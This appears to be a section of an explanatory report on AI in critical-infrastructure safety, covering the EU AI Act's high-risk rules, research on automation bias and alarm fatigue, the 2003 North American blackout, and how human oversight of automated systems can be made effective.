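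Models have improved a great deal since December 2025, so the argument from reliability is now weaker. Other points in the same guidance will stay relevant longer. Developers usually build some randomness into a language model's answers, whereas a safety system should respond to the same emergency in the same way every time. Someone who can add text to the model's input may also be able to change what it does. The agencies also doubt whether current methods of explaining a model's decisions are adequate for industrial sites.

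A language model could still summarise alarms for an operator who makes the decision. But if the operator reads only the summary, the model has in effect made the decision, and the rule has achieved little.

### Which systems the EU AI Act covers

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, is binding and puts its heaviest duties on systems it classes as *high-risk*. These include AI used as a "safety component" in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) interpret this narrowly. The system must directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity, and its user must be an organisation that a national government has formally identified as critical. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a briefing by the law firm McCann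 FitzGerald, points out that the same software is outside the category when used at a site without that status.

The draft and the European Commission's online list give examples, some of which match systems described in earlier sections:

| AI system | High-risk? | Commission's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras, radar and drone control around an electricity site | Yes | Directly protects the infrastructure |
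| Pressure sensing in a drinking-water network | Yes | Is a safety component |
| Finding anomalies in grid data, to support decisions on stability or shutdown | Yes | Concerns critical functions |
| Warning a grid control room of a likely outage | No | One precaution among several, and it does not act by itself |
| Patrol robots in a heating plant | No | Can detect problems but not act on them |
| Watching a grid's communication network for intruders | No | Serves only cyber-security |

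The last row follows from one of the Act's recitals, the explanatory notes that precede its articles. The recital excludes components intended solely for cyber-security, and the Commission reasons that such tools have no direct safety role. A program that looks for suspicious network traffic protects data and computers, and any benefit to the pumps or turbines is indirect.

That legal distinction is coherent, but a single intrusion can easily involve both sides of it. At the smaller Polish heat plant, somebody who entered through a network stopped a turbine. Monitoring that might have caught the preceding week of exploration would probably be exempt from the high-risk rules, while a camera watching the fence of an electricity site would not. The word "solely" leaves some room, because a detector that checks both network messages and pump readings, as some of the better grid detectors do,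 could have a safety purpose and so be covered by those rules.

The draft is also hard to apply to systems that only warn people. The third and fourth rows of the table describe nearly the same activity, and a company could plausibly describe its product either way. The Commission excludes the outage warning partly because no outage follows if the system wrongly predicts one. This reasoning covers false alarms but not missed outages, and a control room that has come to depend on the warnings may be in danger when an outage comes without one.

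An amendment adopted in July 2026 may have the opposite effect. According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), systems count as safety components if their failure would endanger health and safety. The amendment's effect will depend largely on whether regulators treat a missed warning as that kind of failure.

Another passage in the draft is hard to reconcile with the example of perimeter cameras. Under that passage, a component designed solely to prevent damage caused by third parties is not a safety component, and an intruder is ordinarily a third party. The passage mentions online intermediaries, so the drafters probably meant something narrower, but a camera supplier could cite it to try to avoid the high-risk rules.

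The infrastructure list does not include airports. AI in civil aviation can be high-risk as part of a regulated product, but aviation law then sets the detailed requirements. The draft also leaves out safety components in nuclear energy production, which other laws cover.

### What Articles 14 and 15 require, and when

Article 14 of the Act requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), those people should understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, and be able to disregard or override that output or stop the system safely. They should also remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations.

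The Act does not require anyone to approve each output of an infrastructure system. It is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. In most cases, two competent people must separately confirm a match from such a system before anyone acts on it.

Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cyber-security. High-risk systems must perform consistently and withstand faults, for example through backup or fail-safe plans. They must also resist attempts to alter their behaviour, including through poisoned training data and adversarial examples. The article sets no figures, so an "appropriate" detection rate under attack could be 95% or 60%, and it has no rule for choosing which attacker to test against.

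Technical standards are supposed to fill such gaps, and a company that follows the official ones can presume it complies. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines for these standards in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.

Partly for this reason, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules. They apply from 2 December 2027 to the infrastructure systems in the table, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Systems already in use before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private electricity company could therefore install a detector before December 2027 and run it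 for years without having to comply. Learned models need regular retraining, so how long such a detector stays exempt will depend largely on whether retraining counts as a significant design change.

*Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that by focusing on the companies that provide AI, the Act does not adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. A supplier can use the manual to warn against trusting the system too much, but the operator decides how many screens each person watches and how long a shift lasts.

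### Watching for something that rarely happens

During the Second World War the Royal Air Force wanted to know how long a radar operator could search for submarines before missing them. Mackworth (1948), in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search*, had people watch a pointer that moved round a blank dial one step a second. Twelve times in each half hour it made a double step, and they had to press a key. Over two hours, the share of double steps they missed was:

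| Half hour | Missed |
|---|---|
| First | 16% |
| Second | 26% |
| Third | 27% |
| Fourth | 28% |

Most of the decline in detection came early in the watch, so cutting a four-hour watch to two would have helped little. Mackworth found that alternating half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest avoided the decline.

The pointer task was duller than control-room work, and its signal was faint and brief. Software also changes the job, because an alarm calls the operator to the screen. But someone still has to judge the alarms, and people do that less well too when real problems are rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures, a rough imitation of baggage screening. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

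Fleck and Mitroff (2007) then found that the effect largely disappeared if people could correct their last answer. Many of the misses in that experiment seem to have been hasty key presses by people used to answering "no". If that carries over to control rooms, a button for reopening the last alarm would be a cheap improvement, but it would not help if nobody had recognised the intruder.

Neither result explains Gaza, where the lookouts did notice the preparations and commanders ignored their warnings.

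### Trusting the machine too much

Aviation researchers have measured over-trust in automation most carefully. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had people steer a simulated aircraft and manage its fuel while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges. They were supposed to notice when the system failed to correct a fault. People whose system had constant reliability noticed about a third of these failures, compared with about four fifths for those whose system alternated between high and low reliability.

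When watching the gauges was their only task, people noticed most of the failures in both conditions. This matters for staffing because an operator who also answers the telephone and fills in maintenance forms is in a situation more like the difficult version of the experiment, in which people had other tasks as well.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, tested 80 students on a simulated flight. Half had a computer aid that prompted them when something needed attention. On six occasions, the aid gave no prompt although the instruments showed a problem. Students without the aid responded correctly to 97% of these events, and students with it to 59%. On six other occasions, the instruments contradicted the aid's recommendation. Students followed the wrong advice about 65% of the time, although they had been told that the instruments were reliable and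 the aid was not perfect.

Trained operators differ from students, but they can also miss automation failures. In a simulator study published by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues in 1998, 25 airline pilots missed about 55% of the automation failures that they could have caught from other instruments.

These experiments are old, and their automation was much simpler than a modern model. The students' aid was wrong or silent in about one event in eight. Operators of a model that makes one mistake in a thousand would get far less practice at catching mistakes, so over-trust could be worse, though they would also have fewer mistakes to catch.

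### Too many alarms

Operators can also respond to too few alarms. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) interrupted students with alarms during a demanding task and set the share of real alarms at 25%, 50% or 75%. About nine in ten students roughly matched their response rate to that share, so when a quarter of the alarms were real, they answered about a quarter.

This would be disastrous for a security monitor. Suppose a detector catches 99% of intrusions, one alarm in ten is real, and staff answer one alarm in ten at random. The site then responds to about 10% of intrusions. In practice, staff do not choose at random, because they can glance at a camera or recognise a familiar fault. The loss is smaller if these checks help them tell intrusions from false alarms.

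Too many alarms can overwhelm staff even when they want to answer every one. At the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, in 1994, a lightning strike disrupted the plant, and some hours later an explosion injured 26 people. Britain's Health and Safety Executive found that the two operators on duty received 275 alarms in the 11 minutes before the explosion, or one every two to three seconds. Engineers had marked 87% of the control system's 2,040 alarms as high priority, so the operators could learn almost nothing from an alarm's priority.

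The refinery incident involved no AI and no attacker, but an attacker could cause a similar flood of alarms on purpose. British engineering guidance treats ten alarms in the first ten minutes of an upset as about what an operator can manage, which is a useful target for a site testing whether its operators could keep up with alerts in an emergency.

### The alarms that stopped in 2003

On 14 August 2003 about 50 million people in the north-eastern United States and Ontario lost power. The blackout began in Ohio, in the area of the utility FirstEnergy, whose alarm software had stalled without alerting the operators. The software used no AI. The times below come from the 2004 final report of the US and Canadian governments' task force.

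| Eastern time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 14:14 | FirstEnergy's alarm software stalls |
| 14:32 | A neighbouring company telephones about a line that briefly disconnected |
| 15:05 | A major line touches a tree and disconnects |
| 15:32 | A second does the same |
| 15:41 | A third does the same |
| 16:06 | A fourth, now overloaded, disconnects, and failures spread |
| 16:13 | The cascade is essentially over |

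For more than an hour the operators did not know that their alarms had stopped. They were used to the system alerting them to trouble, so they took the silence as a sign that the grid was healthy. They had seen no alarm for the line that the neighbouring company asked about, and the call did not lead them to discover the fault. The regional body should have given a second opinion, but its state-estimation software had not worked properly since shortly after noon.

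The company's computer staff received an automatic alert when a server failed, and by 15:08 they had restarted it. The repair appeared to have worked because the server was running, but the alarms had not come back. The staff did not check with the operators whether the alarms were working.

A detector that has found nothing and one that has stopped working look the same from the control room. The usual remedy is a *heartbeat*, a test alarm sent at regular intervals whose absence is a warning. If the software had sent one every five minutes, the operators could have learned of the failure by about 14:20, some 45 minutes before the first major line was lost. The test has to run from a simulated event at the sensor to the operator's screen, because a signal that confirmed only that the server was on would have given false reassurance at 15:08.

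### The case against relying on people

Critics of human oversight can cite the same blackout. After 16:06 the cascade took about seven minutes, with most of the damage in the last three, which was too fast for anyone in a control room to follow. Faults on power lines need an even faster response. Protection relays disconnect the faulty lines in a fraction of a second, and requiring a person to approve each disconnection would wreck the equipment.

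Speed is only part of the objection. A reviewer who is tired or over-trusting may add delay and mistakes without removing many. Suppose, with mostly invented numbers, that a model makes 1,000 recommendations, 20 of them wrong. A reviewer who catches 35% of the wrong ones, about the rate in the 1999 experiment, and rejects 3% of the right ones stops 7 mistakes and introduces 29. The total rises from 20 to 42. An alert reviewer who catches 80% and rejects 1% stops 16 and introduces about 10, which brings the total down to 14. Whether the reviewer helps therefore depends on working conditions that the phrase "human in the loop" does not specify. (It also depends on costs, since a needless shutdown may be much cheaper than a flood.)

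Broader evidence supports the doubt. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Where the AI alone did better than people alone, adding people tended to make the results worse. As models improve, they will do better than people on more tasks.

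An interviewee in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* complains that too many people see oversight as a panacea and stop worrying about the AI once somebody is watching it. The practical danger is that a company may keep a reviewer mainly to have somebody to blame, while spending less on the sensors and tests that would have found the fault.

### What people can usefully do

Defenders of human oversight can accept nearly all of these objections, because most concern one kind of oversight, in which a person approves each action. People can also set limits in advance, check the system against independent evidence, and take over when it fails. The objections apply to these tasks to different degrees.

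**Setting limits** in advance avoids the problem of speed. Engineers have time to debate a relay's settings, and the relay then acts faster than any person could. An AI controller can work the same way if a separate, simpler device enforces its limits. But limits can be wrong. The relay that disconnected the fourth line in 2003 reacted to a heavy overload as though it were a short circuit, and similar settings elsewhere helped the failure spread. People need to review the limits after near misses and after any large change to the plant.

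**Checking independently** means looking at evidence that the system did not supply, preferably before seeing its answer. The students in 1999 had accurate instruments and often did not use them, so making the evidence available is not enough. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested ways of making people think first, such as asking for their own decision before showing the AI's. Among 199 participants, these methods reduced over-reliance more than explaining the AI's advice did. Participants liked the most effective designs least, which suggests that an operator who lets staff choose their own screen layout may lose the benefit.

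Independent checks take time, so a site can't apply them to hundreds of alerts a day. They suit the few decisions that are costly and hard to reverse, such as closing an airport or shutting down a treatment plant.

To take over from automation, operators need the manual skills that the seven countries' agencies want them to keep, and research on pilots helps to identify those skills. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator with the automation switched off. The pilots' hand-flying had mostly held up, even though some seldom practised. They had more trouble keeping track of where the aircraft was and working out which instrument had failed. If control rooms are similar, drills in opening valves by hand would train the skill that staff are least likely to forget. A harder and more useful drill would have staff decide which readings to believe on a screen where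 some are false.

Neither the AI Act nor the 2025 guidance requires a person to approve every action at an infrastructure site, so both allow this division of work. However, neither provides a measure of whether the people succeed. Airports measure this in baggage screening with software that inserts pictures of weapons into the X-ray images of ordinary bags and records whether the screener reacts. A control room could do the same with planted alarms and wrong advice. If staff caught 13 of 20 false recommendations in a month, their manager would know the catch rate was roughly 65% and could see whether it fell on night shifts. These tests would also make real faults less surprising, because staff would come to expect the system to be wrong sometimes.
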